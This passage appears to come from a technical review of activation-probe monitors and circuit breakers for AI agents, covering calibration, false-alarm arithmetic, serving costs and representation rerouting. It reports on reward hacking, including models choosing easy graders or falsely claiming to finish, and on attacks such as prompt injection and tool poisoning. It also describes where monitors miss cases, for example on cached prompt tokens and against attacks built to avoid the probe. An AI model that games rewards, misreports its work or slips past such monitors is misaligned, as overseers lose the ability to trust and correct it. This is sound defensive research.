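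However, the user had asked for every overwrite in the data. In a third of the runs, the user told the agent to diagnose the bug and leave existing files alone, and the agent obeyed in all 2,110 commands. The probe therefore detects that a file is about to change, but nobody has tested it on an agent that is breaking a rule. An operator could turn the probe on only when the user has forbidden edits, so that any edit it detected would break the user's rule. But the operator could also prevent those edits without a classifier by making the existing files read-only. The probe would be more useful where file permissions cannot express the rule, for example when the agent may edit a file for one purpose but not for another.

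The labels also record what happened rather than what the agent was trying to do. In one run, the agent wrote a script to patch a file but ran it from the wrong folder, so the script crashed and the call was labeled harmless. One step later, the agent ran the same patch from the right folder, and that call was labeled an overwrite. A breaker should treat the two calls alike, since the agent was attempting the same patch both times.

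### Reward hacking depends on what the agent can do

An agent can also cause trouble by reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without doing the task. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, tested whether a reward-hacking score predicts the agent's next step. They used a text game of household chores and added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming to have finished. They fine-tuned five versions of Qwen: Control on harmless examples, Hack on examples of reward hacking, and three others on mixtures of the two. The score came from a classifier on SAE features, trained to distinguish Control's activations from Hack's.

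| Version of Qwen | Mean reward-hacking score | Steps with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.495 | 0.1% |
| Mix05 | 0.816 | 0.3% |
| Mix10 | 0.283 | 2.5% |
| Mix50 | 0.894 | 22.5% |
| Hack | 0.966 | 1.0% |

Hack, the version with the highest score, rarely cheated, and Mix10 cheated more often than Control despite a much lower score. Wilhelm and Kao interpret the score as a sign of a general tendency that a model acts on only when it has the opportunity. For example, a model inclined to pick an easy grader can't do so when there is only one. They also list an overall exploit rate of 45% for Mix50, but their total of 184 exploits fits only the rates shown here, so the higher figure probably counts each exploit under two labels.

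Their proposed monitor therefore estimates the probability of a bad next step from both kinds of information:

P(bad next step) = sigmoid(w·[z, c] + b)

Here z summarizes the reward-hacking score and the token entropy during the agent's reasoning. The context c includes the step number, the previous action and whether a way to cheat is available. The reward-hacking score alone predicted any bad action with an AUROC of 0.565, entropy alone with 0.601, and all the features together with 0.667. Even the combined prediction is weak, and "bad" covers 53% of steps, including invalid moves that are more clumsy than dangerous.

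The case for using context is weaker for detecting actual cheating. The reward-hacking score alone had the highest AUROC in the comparison, 0.769, against 0.756 with everything included. Wilhelm and Kao prefer a precision-based measure, on which the score and entropy together did best. Flagging the 20% of steps that the reward-hacking score ranked riskiest caught 68% of the exploits, but about 11 of every 12 flags were false alarms.

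Even the 0.769 may not show that the score predicts the next step, because the test combined all five versions of the model. By the rates above, about 137 of the 184 exploits came from Mix50, so a classifier that only recognized whether Mix50 was running would reach an AUROC of about 0.84. An operator runs one version, so the relevant test is whether the score separates exploits from other steps within that version. The best result for Mix50 alone was 0.834, using the reward-hacking score, but it comes from one of several settings and includes only 39 exploits.

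Wilhelm and Kao also tried subtracting the reward-hacking direction from the activations while the agent ran. Subtracting it at every token reduced cheating in the three mixed versions, but subtracting it only when the score crossed a threshold, as a breaker would, worked less consistently.

### Probes trained on ordinary mistakes

Attacks change often and operators may have few examples of them, whereas ordinary tool errors are easy to collect. It would be convenient if a probe trained on those errors also caught the wrong calls that an agent makes under attack. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, tested this on AgentDojo with three open models. They trained probes only on runs without an attack, then scored unfamiliar tasks with no attack and under three kinds of attack. The probe read the last token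 before the call. They compared it with the average entropy of the tokens in the call itself, which needs no training. Each cell gives the AUROC of the probe, then that of entropy:

| Model | No attack | Prompt injection | System override | Tool poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.699 / 0.718 | 0.676 / 0.723 | 0.621 / 0.711 | 0.711 / 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 / 0.799 | 0.642 / 0.819 | 0.575 / 0.782 | 0.642 / 0.799 |
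| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 / 0.736 | 0.702 / 0.763 | 0.431 / 0.758 | 0.731 / 0.759 |

Entropy scored higher in all twelve cells. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Bhandari and Lingthep found a significant difference only for Qwen2.5-14B under system override, where the probe did worse than chance and tended to rate correct calls as riskier than wrong ones. Under prompt injection and tool poisoning, the probes did about as well as without an attack. Their main problem was that they were weak even without one. This may be partly because they read only the final layer and had about 340 training steps per model.

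Their labels are also only loosely related to harm. A step counts as wrong if its calls differ from the benchmark's reference solution, even if only in their order, so two harmless lookups in the wrong order count as an error, as does a payment to an attacker. The tests used recorded runs, and according to the paper, the rankings cannot show whether blocking the flagged calls would help.

The good results for entropy give some support to the observation by Zhu and colleagues that entropy was high while hijacked agents wrote malicious calls. Computing entropy requires only the token probabilities, so a developer without access to activations may be able to use it. But the entropy score is an average over the whole call, so it is available later than the probe's score.

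## Setting the threshold: early-abort probes and a robot monitor

Probes trained on ordinary tool errors ranked those errors poorly, but even a probe that ranks well can make a poor breaker. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a linear probe on OpenVLA, an open model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulated runs that failed, the probe separated the steps just before the failure from the rest with an AUROC of 0.972. Yet when they set a threshold and tested the monitor on clean runs (those with an undisturbed camera image), it started an average of 3.32 warnings per run.

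The two figures come from different comparisons. For the AUROC, the researchers covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut the robot's success rate from 57% to 17%. They then ranked steps within the failed runs, without including any clean runs. For the warnings, they set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from clean runs, so about 5% of clean steps exceeded it. A warning began after the score exceeded the threshold twice in a row, lasted three steps and could not restart for another five.

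Warnings were active during only 2.63% of clean steps. At three steps per warning, 3.32 warnings per run cover about 10 steps, which implies that a run lasted about 380 steps. Fewer than 1% of steps started a warning, but each run had hundreds of steps at which one could start.

Some of those warnings may have been justified, since 43% of clean runs failed in the main experiment. The count also comes from the same runs that set the threshold, so it is not an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. The training and test runs shared tasks, starting positions and random seed, which weakens the AUROC as evidence. The AUROC fell to 0.689 when the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it. In an exploratory test where the first warning ended the run, the monitor stopped 91% of the runs with the black rectangle. Since 17% of such runs had succeeded without the monitor,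 it probably stopped some that would have succeeded.

### False alarms per run

If each check of a harmless run has a probability f of raising a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false stop in n checks is:

Pr(at least one false stop) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table illustrates this with made-up run lengths. Zhu and colleagues reported results for their banking probe, and Chauhan and Revankar for CIFT, at the first two rates in the table.

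| False alarms per check | 10 checks | 20 checks | 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 1.5% | 14% | 26% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

In practice, checks are rarely independent, because one odd document can raise the score at every later step. Gao points out that without the independence assumption, the chance of falsely stopping a run can lie anywhere between f and nf, up to a maximum of 100%. With a 5% false-alarm rate per check and 20 checks, it could be 5% if the same few runs cause all the alarms, or 100% if every alarm falls in a different run. More data on individual checks cannot show where in this range the chance lies, so the operator has to count alarms per run.

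Low rates also take a lot of data to demonstrate. To keep false stops below 1% of 50-check runs, f must be about 0.02% if checks are independent. If the true rate were that high, the chance of seeing no alarm in m harmless checks would be (1 − f)ᵐ. For a clean record to be convincing at the usual 95% confidence, this chance must be 5% or less:

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 15,000

Those 15,000 checks amount to 300 runs of 50 checks each. With a limit of 1% per run, the same formula applied to whole runs requires 299 harmless runs without an alarm. This is almost the same amount of data, but the checks within a run no longer have to be independent.

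### When harmful calls are rare

Suppose that one call in 10,000 is harmful, and that a breaker catches 97.39% of harmful calls with a false-positive rate of 5%, as Zhu and colleagues' probe did on recorded Qwen3-8B runs. In 10,000 calls, it would trip about 500 times on harmless calls and about once on a harmful call, so about one trip in 500 would be correct. With CIFT's false-positive rate of 1.5% and a similar detection rate, about one trip in 150 would be correct. For half the trips to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%.

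The general formula for precision uses the share of harmful cases π and the true- and false-positive rates (TPR and FPR):

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that read records of an agent's tool calls instead of activations. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. When they assumed a 2% attack rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when they varied only the share of harmless cases that resembled attacks.

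How much false trips matter depends on what a trip does. If a trip starts a second check that takes about a second, 500 false trips add a little over eight minutes of checking per 10,000 calls. If each trip ends the user's task, the breaker could ruin up to 500 tasks to stop one harmful call.

### A good ranking that catches nothing

A low false-positive rate puts the threshold among the highest-scoring harmless cases, while AUROC averages over all cases. If 8% of harmless cases outscore every harmful one, and every harmful case outscores the other 92%, the AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that allows 5% false positives catches none of the harmful cases.

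Gao found something similar on AgentDojo. He set each threshold on one group of tasks and tested it on different tasks, with a Qwen2.5-7B agent attempting each case ten times. A probe that averaged activations over the whole request ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt was unsafe. A probe on the final token caught two.

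With the threshold loosened to a setting meant to allow 10% false alarms, the final-token probe caught 20 of the 38 unsafe cases but raised a false alarm in 14 of the 75 cases with safe attempts, or 18.7%. Gao calculates that there would have been about a 0.2% chance of so many false alarms if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. A monitor built from the visible text did no better, catching 22 unsafe cases and raising 15 false alarms. Gao had planned for at least 40 unsafe cases, so he treats the detection figures as inconclusive.

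Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC can make the breaker worse. In another test, on predicting whether a model would refuse a request, Gao trained a probe to rank well specifically at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC was lower (0.918 instead of 0.934), but at the 10% setting it caught more refusals (81.1% instead of 77.8%) with fewer false alarms (6.7% instead of 8.7%). However, he tried this after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt at the 5% setting lowered detection.

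### Stopping runs that are going to fail

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict ordinary failure instead of harm, so that an agent can abandon a hopeless task early. They first chose how many good runs they were willing to lose, then searched for the thresholds that saved the most computation within that limit.

They used two text environments. In TextCraft, an agent makes an item by following crafting recipes, and in WebShop it searches for a product and buys it. They recorded 800 runs for each of three small models in each environment. Their "cascade" is a series of gates, one after each of the first six rounds, and a run stops if it fails any of them. Unlike the cascades discussed earlier, it does not hand suspicious cases to a monitor that uses more compute.

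They built it in five stages:

1. For each round, they trained a logistic probe to predict whether the run would eventually fail. It reads the residual stream at the last token of the agent's action. They scored each run with a probe that had not seen its task.
2. They divided the tasks into 20% for setting thresholds, 20% for choosing between designs and 60% for testing.
3. For each gate, they set thresholds for several possible survival rates between 85% and 100%, where the survival rate is the share of successful runs that the gate must let through. At 100%, the gate is off.
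4. They simulated all 46,656 combinations of the six gates' survival rates. Among those that met the overall target with two percentage points to spare, they chose the one that saved the most tokens. If none met it, the cascade would stop nothing.
5. For a formal guarantee, an operator can then freeze the cascade and test it on fresh runs.

The target in stage 4 is recall, which here means the share of eventually successful runs that pass every gate. A target of 90% lets the cascade stop one in ten of the runs that would have succeeded. The gates need a joint target because their mistakes can add up. If two gates each pass 98% of successful runs, together they pass 98% when they stop the same runs and 96% when they stop different ones.

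In stage 3, Ruan and colleagues allow for luck in the calibration sample. If k of n successful runs pass a gate, they calculate a lower limit on the gate's true survival rate, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound:

lower limit = Beta⁻¹(0.05; k, n − k + 1)

Beta⁻¹ is the 5% point of a beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion. The chosen threshold is the lowest at which this limit still meets the gate's required survival rate. With 100 successful runs and a requirement of 90%, the gate may stop at most four of them, rather than the ten that the 90% figure alone would allow.

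The table shows the share of generated tokens saved. The single gate is the best cascade with only one gate.

| Environment and model | Six gates, 90% recall target | Single gate, 90% | Six gates, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 29.9% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
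| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 2.8% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Using several gates helps most when the signal appears late. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, the probe's AUROC was 0.591 after the first round and 0.896 after the third. An early gate would have stopped many good runs, while a single late gate would have saved less. Requiring the same survival rate at every gate saved at most 8.3% at the 90% target and nothing in WebShop.

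Average recall stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the target in every configuration, so the 90% cascades stopped roughly one in ten runs that would have succeeded. If the Qwen-2.5-7B agent on TextCraft keeps 90% of its successes and uses 39.8% of its original tokens, each success takes about 44% as many tokens as before. That is worthwhile if the user can easily retry a wrongly stopped task, but Ruan and colleagues did not test retries.

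An individual operator could do worse than the average. Ruan and colleagues repeated the procedure on 20 random splits of the TextCraft data for Qwen-2.5-7B. Depending on the recall target, up to 12 of the 20 resulting cascades missed it without the two-point margin, and up to four missed it with the margin.

The formal test in stage 5 needs 299 successful runs to certify 99% recall, the same number as in the false-alarm calculation, because both limit mistakes to 1% of runs. The test assumes the runs are independent, but runs of the same task tend to resemble each other. Ruan and colleagues recorded eight runs of each TextCraft task, so 299 runs from a few dozen tasks would be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

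Stopping runs based on activations saved more than stopping them based on simple measures of behavior, such as token probabilities, reply length and the number of error messages. At the 95% target, the activation probe saved 42.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, compared with 24.8% for the behavioral measures. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, the figures were 41.6% and 9.9%. The researchers did not compare the probe with a classifier trained on the text, a method that often matched the probe in the experiments on unsafe calls.

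The researchers calculated all these savings by replaying recorded runs. They never used the cascade to stop a live agent, and they did not measure the delay it would add. Failure is also far more common than harm. In a third environment, ALFWorld, Qwen-2.5-7B failed in 227 of 477 attempts, so a failure alarm is much more likely to be right than an alarm for a one-in-10,000 event.

### Conformal calibration and a changed workload

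Split conformal calibration is a simpler way to set a threshold. The operator trains the probe, freezes it, and scores n harmless cases that played no part in the training. To allow a false-positive rate of α, the operator sorts those scores from lowest to highest and takes:

τ = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th lowest score

The brackets mean rounding up, and the breaker stops the agent when a score exceeds τ. With 99 harmless cases and α = 5%, τ is the 95th lowest score. If a new harmless case is just like the other 99, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. It exceeds τ only if it ranks among the top five, which has a probability of 5%. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, write the same rule as a p-value:

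p(x) = (1 + number of harmless scores at least as high as the score of x) / (n + 1)

The breaker trips when p(x) ≤ α. The p-value is not the probability that x is harmful, and calibration does not improve the probe's ranking. Bista and colleagues tested the method on emails, using the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to rate how likely each was to be phishing. For a target false-positive rate of 1%, a threshold tuned the ordinary way produced a rate of 4.0% and caught 93.8% of the phishing emails. The conformal threshold produced a rate of 0.8% and caught 87.5%.

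The conformal guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, so one operator's set may give a threshold that is too loose. When Ruan and colleagues used this kind of threshold for a single gate with a 95% recall target, average recall was 93.3% for Llama-3.2-3B and 94.0% for Qwen3-1.7B. The stricter Clopper–Pearson gates passed between 96.6% and 97.7% of successful runs across all three models, but saved less computation. They also need more data. For a false-positive rate of 0.02%, the conformal formula gives a usable threshold with 4,999 harmless checks, about a third of the 15,000 needed for 95% confidence.

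Both methods need future harmless cases to resemble the calibration cases. Conformal calibration formally requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probabilities. A new tool, a different customer or a holiday surge in refund requests can break this condition. Updating the model changes the activations, so the operator has to calibrate again. Bista and colleagues' bound on the false-positive rate rises from α to α + ε, where ε is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new harmless workloads. An ε of 5 percentage points could raise a 1% rate to 6%.

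*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a text-comparing guardrail whose threshold produced no alarms on 192 harmless calibration replies from each of two models. On new request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.81% of one model's harmless replies and 35.94% of the other's. If the new replies had been like the calibration replies, a false-alarm rate above about 1.6% would have been unlikely.

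*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) found a similar pattern in monitors of tool calls. A single frozen threshold stayed within its risk budget in only 14 of 24 conditions, and it exceeded the budget by more as the workload moved further from the calibration data. The paper recommends measuring that shift and recalibrating before the shift is large enough to push risk over the budget. This works for gradual changes in ordinary traffic, but it may miss an attack designed to avoid the probe, because such an attack can leave the harmless workload unchanged.

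### One high score or several in a row

A breaker can reduce false stops by stopping only after two high scores in a row. If checks are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, this cuts the chance of a false stop in 20 checks from 64% to about 4.4%. To match that, a breaker that stops on one high score would need a threshold strict enough to lower its false-alarm rate to about 0.23% per check. Waiting for two alarms works better if danger raises the score for several checks, but not if it produces one sharp peak, which a strict single threshold is more likely to catch.

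In practice, high scores tend to cluster, so requiring consecutive crossings prevents fewer warnings than it would if scores were independent. Mahato and Ren's robot monitor required two crossings in a row. With 5% of steps above the threshold, independent scores would have produced about 0.9 warnings in a 380-step run, but the monitor averaged 3.32.

Waiting for a second score can also let the harm happen. If the breaker checks an agent once per tool call, the first bad email will be sent before that score arrives. The breaker can wait safely only if both scores come before the call is sent, for example from different tokens of the same call. Ruan and colleagues' gates stop on a single high score, which suits their purpose because a run that fails a little later only uses more tokens.

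*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) controls false alarms over a whole run without assuming that the run's checks are independent. It takes the highest score from each successful calibration run and sets the threshold near the top of those maximums. A new run triggers an alarm if any of its scores exceeds that threshold, so the calibration accounts for both run length and clustering.

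Their method also combines evidence from several steps. At each step t, it estimates how much more likely the scores so far, S₁ to S_t, would be in a failing run than in a successful one:

M_t = p(S₁, …, S_t | failure) / p(S₁, …, S_t | success)

Suppose three independent scores are each three times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one. The likelihood ratio is 3 after one score and 27 after all three. If the probabilities were known exactly, stopping runs when the ratio exceeds 20 would cause false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs. The three scores would then trigger an alarm together, though none would alone. A low score would bring the ratio back down. Because the real probabilities are unknown, Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier and set the threshold from its maximum values in calibration runs. They report that, across six datasets and three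 agents, this detected more failing runs than a threshold on the raw scores. The scores came from verifiers, which are models that judge each step of an agent's work, but the same calculation can be done with scores from an activation probe.

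## What a per-token check costs: streaming moderation with hidden-state probes

Combining scores from many tokens is practical only if each score takes little time and compute. *Stop Early, Spend Less* (Shu, Li and Xue, 2026) measures both for a probe that can halt a chatbot's reply while the model is still writing it. The probe is for moderation, or keeping unsafe text from readers, and the task involves no tools.

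### A recipe for halting text

The researchers used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. They trained the probe to copy the verdicts of Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard model trained to classify unsafe text. The training data were Chinese prompts and replies from Zhuyi, an in-house collection.

They chose layer 21 because probes improved sharply between layers 18 and 21 and then levelled off. At that layer, a small neural network with 1,024 hidden units agreed with the guard more often than a linear probe did (F1 of 0.941 against 0.892). The layer may matter less for other models. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, describes a probe that read only the final layer and reached an AUROC of 0.9648 on unsafe replies. Reading three layers raised it to 0.9677.

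Next, the token scores have to become one score for the reply. On finished replies, taking the highest token score worked best, and averaging the top three came within 0.005 of its F1. The 90th percentile did badly on long replies. If 50 tokens in a reply of 1,000 are unsafe, the 90th percentile falls among the safe tokens, however high the other 50 score. A further option is an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight:

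s_t = a·z_t + (1 − a)·s_{t−1}

Here z_t is the score of the newest token, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older scores lose weight. Anthropic found that this kind of probe was the best first stage of a cascade when the added compute had to stay below 5% of the largest model's compute.

Checking every second token instead of every token changed F1 by less than one point on each of three datasets. Checking every fifth token lowered F1 by 1.8 to 6.4 points compared with checking every second token. When the probe checked only every hundredth token, it caught just 19% to 27% of unsafe replies. Unsafe passages were typically 10 to 100 tokens long, so widely spaced checks can miss one entirely.

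The last choice is what triggers a halt. The recommended setting takes the highest score in a window of ten and compares it with a threshold of 2, or a probability of 0.88 after the sigmoid. The software halts the reply after 20 checks above the threshold, consecutive or not. A single spike can't halt a reply alone because it leaves the window before the count reaches 20. But the count does not reset, so a long harmless reply has more chances to reach 20.

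Shu and colleagues chose the trigger settings for each dataset by replaying recorded scores through about 20,000 combinations. With a check every second token, the best combinations reached F1 scores of 0.899 on Zhuyi, 0.750 on BeaverTails (an English dataset) and 0.792 on CSSBench (a Chinese dataset of disguised requests). F1 scores on new data would probably be lower, since each of these is the best result from its search.

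### How much text escaped, and how often the probe was wrong

On Zhuyi, the probe interrupted about 92% of unsafe replies within the first 20% of their tokens. In a 1,000-token reply, up to 200 tokens could therefore reach the reader before the halt. Most of the other 8% used disguised wording, such as sound-alike substitutes for words, and became clearly unsafe only near the end.

Some early halts may be reactions to the request rather than to the reply. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, most unsafe replies in existing datasets turn harmful near the start, so a monitor can do well by reacting to the request. The report introduces a benchmark that includes replies with a safe passage before the unsafe one. Its best probe located the unsafe text more precisely than the best streaming guard, separating safe from unsafe tokens with an AUROC of 0.960 compared with 0.890.

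Halting before any unsafe text appears is harder. The Ant Group researchers took 500 partial replies that were still safe, recorded the probe's score for each and had the model continue each one eight times. About 2% of continuations became unsafe in the lowest-scoring group and 43% in the highest, so halting every reply in even the highest group would have stopped more safe continuations than unsafe ones.

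Shu and colleagues compared the probe with two guard models on 1,000 human-labelled BeaverTails replies, half of them unsafe. One guard read each finished reply, and the other, Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, read it token by token. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP); a multiply-add counts as two.

| | Probe | Guard after the reply | Streaming guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 against human labels | 0.50 by default, 0.795 tuned | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
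| Added delay | about 0.1 ms | 450–600 ms | 40–54 ms |
| Added memory | 8 MB | 14–16 GB | 14–16 GB |
| Added compute per reply | 0.6 billion FLOP | 1.3–8.0 trillion FLOP | 1.3–8.0 trillion FLOP |

The memory and compute ranges cover both guards. The guards used roughly 2,000 to 13,000 times as much compute as the probe, but they were better classifiers. At its default threshold, the probe had a precision of 0.93 and caught 35% of unsafe replies, which implies about 13 false alarms on the 500 safe ones. Tuning the threshold raised the catch rate to 79% but lowered precision to 0.80, implying about 99 false alarms. That is one safe reply in five, far too many for a monitor that ends replies without a second check.

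The false alarm rate depends heavily on the traffic. On five collections of ordinary questions, including school mathematics and programming, the larger SingProbe model flagged an average of 0.01% of its own replies. BeaverTails contains sensitive questions by design, so its safe replies are harder to distinguish from unsafe ones.

### The arithmetic for one token

Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a linear probe needs about 4,096 multiply-adds for one score. Generating one token with an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly one multiply-add per parameter:

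8,000,000,000 / 4,096 ≈ 2,000,000

This is consistent with *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, which reports that probes use about a million times less compute than language-model classifiers. The neural network in the moderation recipe needs more, about 4,096 × 1,024 = 4.2 million multiply-adds per token, but that is still 1/1,900 of the compute needed to generate the token.

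Time does not shrink in the same proportion, because starting any operation on a graphics processor (GPU) takes a fixed amount of time. Sun and colleagues timed linear probes that read every layer at the last prompt token to predict whether a model needs a tool. The probe for Qwen3-1.7B read 59,392 numbers and took 0.38 milliseconds. The one for Llama-3.3-70B read eleven times as many and took 0.69 milliseconds, less than twice as long.

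Shu and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.6 milliseconds per check. If the model waited that long for each check, checking every other token of a 1,000-token reply would add 0.3 seconds, over half the delay of the guard that reads the finished reply. The table's much smaller figure of 0.1 milliseconds makes sense if it counts only the wait at the end of the reply, or if the checks overlap with generation.

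### Reading activations from a running server

The arithmetic also assumes that the activation is already where the probe needs it. One activation of 4,096 numbers takes only 8 KB at two bytes per number, but saving many activations takes far more space. vLLM is widely used open-source software for serving language models. In an example from its developers' *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, four layers over 8,000 tokens produce 268 MB, too much to return with the reply. Holding that much for 32 requests at once would take about 8.6 GB.

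Interrupting the GPU can add more delay than moving the data. To generate quickly, serving software records a sequence of GPU operations, called a CUDA graph, and replays it for each token so that the main processor doesn't have to issue every step. The usual way to read an activation is a forward hook, a function that runs when a layer finishes. A standard Python hook doesn't run during the replay, so the operator has to turn CUDA graphs off to use one. With one request running, *ProbeX*, an open-source project that tests probes on live servers, measured a resulting increase in time per token of 194% in vLLM and 76% in SGLang, a similar program. Reading activations with a custom operation recorded inside the graph added about 0%. The moderation recipe uses a forward hook in vLLM, so an operator who copies it should check that CUDA graphs still work.

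Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, tested a heavier task, copying every layer's activations to main memory. With a tool that made generation wait for each copy, the time per token was five to eight times normal. Their own system, DMI-Lib, buffers the data on the GPU and moves it out in the background, which added less than 10% to the time per token at up to 16 requests a second. This works only while the connection to main memory is fast enough. When they recorded data at 325 points in the model during prompt processing, the overhead rose to 575–726%.

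A model produces activations faster when processing a prompt than when writing a reply, so a breaker that exports them from long tool results needs particular care. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* reports that vLLM's built-in extraction cut prompt-processing speed by 20% for a single request and 42% for a batch of 32, while DMI-Lib cut it by 14% and 3%. ProjectDMX develops DMI-Lib, so independent measurements would be useful.

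A breaker can avoid most of these transfers by running the probe on the GPU and exporting only the score, which takes a few bytes instead of 8 KB. This also reduces a privacy risk. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) warns that stored activations can contain sensitive information from the prompt and need access controls.

### Waiting for scores in a shared server

Ant Group's probe runs inside the serving software, and its researchers measured the slowdown with 1 to 32 simultaneous requests, each with 8,192 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens. The time between output tokens grew by less than 0.5% at every load. Scoring the prompt as well increased the time to the first output token by about 1% to 2%. These are the best measurements in this report of how much a probe slows generation, but they cover only scoring, not the delay from holding back each token until its score arrives.

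*Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) gives an idea of how much such a wait might slow generation, though it describes a different kind of model. That model feeds an internal state from one token into the computation of the next, so the next step has to wait for that state. In vLLM, this increased the time per token from 4.670 to 4.782 milliseconds with one request on an H100 GPU. A breaker could avoid the wait by starting the next token while the probe scores the last one, and discarding the extra token if the score is too high.

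Servers batch requests from many users, because generating one token at a time for one user leaves much of a GPU idle. The probe can score the whole batch in one operation. But if the software waits for a slow check on one request before starting the next step, every user in the batch waits. Halting one reply frees a place for another request but doesn't speed up the current step.

Speculative decoding complicates per-token scoring. A smaller draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them in one pass and keeps those before the first disagreement. If the draft model proposes four tokens and the main model keeps two, the pass still produces activations for all four. The software must drop the scores for the two rejected tokens, or they could push a running count over the trigger. The two accepted tokens arrive together, so the software can't halt between them, but it can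 withhold both until it has their scores.

When a new request begins with text the server has already processed, the server reuses cached results instead of recomputing those tokens' activations, so a probe can miss them. In a *ProbeX* test where many requests shared the same openings, monitors that read tokens inside the prompt missed 94.4% of those tokens. Recomputing everything restored the activations but cut the server's throughput by a factor of about 2.2. A probe on the last prompt token still worked because the server always recomputes that token.

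Agents are especially prone to this problem because each new step usually repeats the earlier conversation. A probe that averages over the whole request, like one of Gao's, would lose most of its input. A probe at the tool-result position can still work if it scores the result when the model first processes it and the application keeps that score for later calls.

### What changes for a tool call

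Unlike streamed text, which a reader sees as it arrives, a tool call has no effect until the software dispatches it. The software can therefore score the arguments while the model writes them and wait only for the final score. Even a wait of 0.6 milliseconds would add little to a call that takes seconds to write. Halting partway through the arguments saves only the remaining tokens, which matters for a call that writes a long file but hardly at all for one that deletes a file by its number.

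A guard can still stop a tool call after reading all of it, whereas in streaming moderation a guard that waits for the finished reply acts too late. This weakens the main argument for replacing the guard with a probe, though a probe would still save time and compute. At 480 milliseconds per check, the figure Shu and colleagues give for the guard, a task with 20 calls would take almost ten seconds longer. An operator might accept a check's delay before a bank transfer but not before every calendar lookup. Since the guards were also more accurate on text, the probe looks more useful for choosing which calls need a guard than for making the final decision.

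A breaker can also combine every score from the finished tool call and make one decision, using a threshold calibrated on whole calls, whereas a moderation probe has to classify a reply before it is complete.

The moderation trigger would not suit short calls. It needs twenty checks, one every second token, which span at least 39 tokens, and a call to delete file 13 can be shorter than that. Such a call would be complete before the trigger could fire, unless the scores had already begun to rise during the agent's reasoning. Using the highest score in the call would avoid this problem, but a single spike could then block the call.

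## What happened when the intervention was switched on

Most of the experiments described so far only scored recorded runs. In a few others, researchers switched the intervention on and counted the harmful actions that remained. One system garbles the model's output when it detects danger, another adds a warning to the model's reasoning, and a third ends the run. The response determines how much harm a correct alarm prevents and how much trouble a false one causes the user.

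### An interruption trained into the weights

The earliest of these methods, representation rerouting, uses no separate monitor. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They trained the model itself to divert its activations when it starts to produce something harmful, so that the output turns into nonsense or a refusal.

The training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful replies, and the other contains ordinary conversations that the model should handle as before. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a small set of added weights in a second copy. At each step they run both copies on the same text and compare the activations, h_old and h_new:

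L_reroute = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)), on harmful text

L_retain = ‖h_old − h_new‖, on ordinary text

L = α(1 − t/2T)·L_reroute + α(t/2T)·L_retain

The rerouting loss is 1 when the two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the second case, the old activation is of little use for continuing the harmful reply. The retain loss penalises any change in the activations on ordinary text. Here t is the current training step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant. Training therefore starts with rerouting alone and ends with the two losses weighted equally.

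Llama-3-8B normally refuses harmful requests, so it rarely enters the states that the method has to reroute. The researchers solved this by deleting the user's request from the training examples and keeping only the harmful reply.

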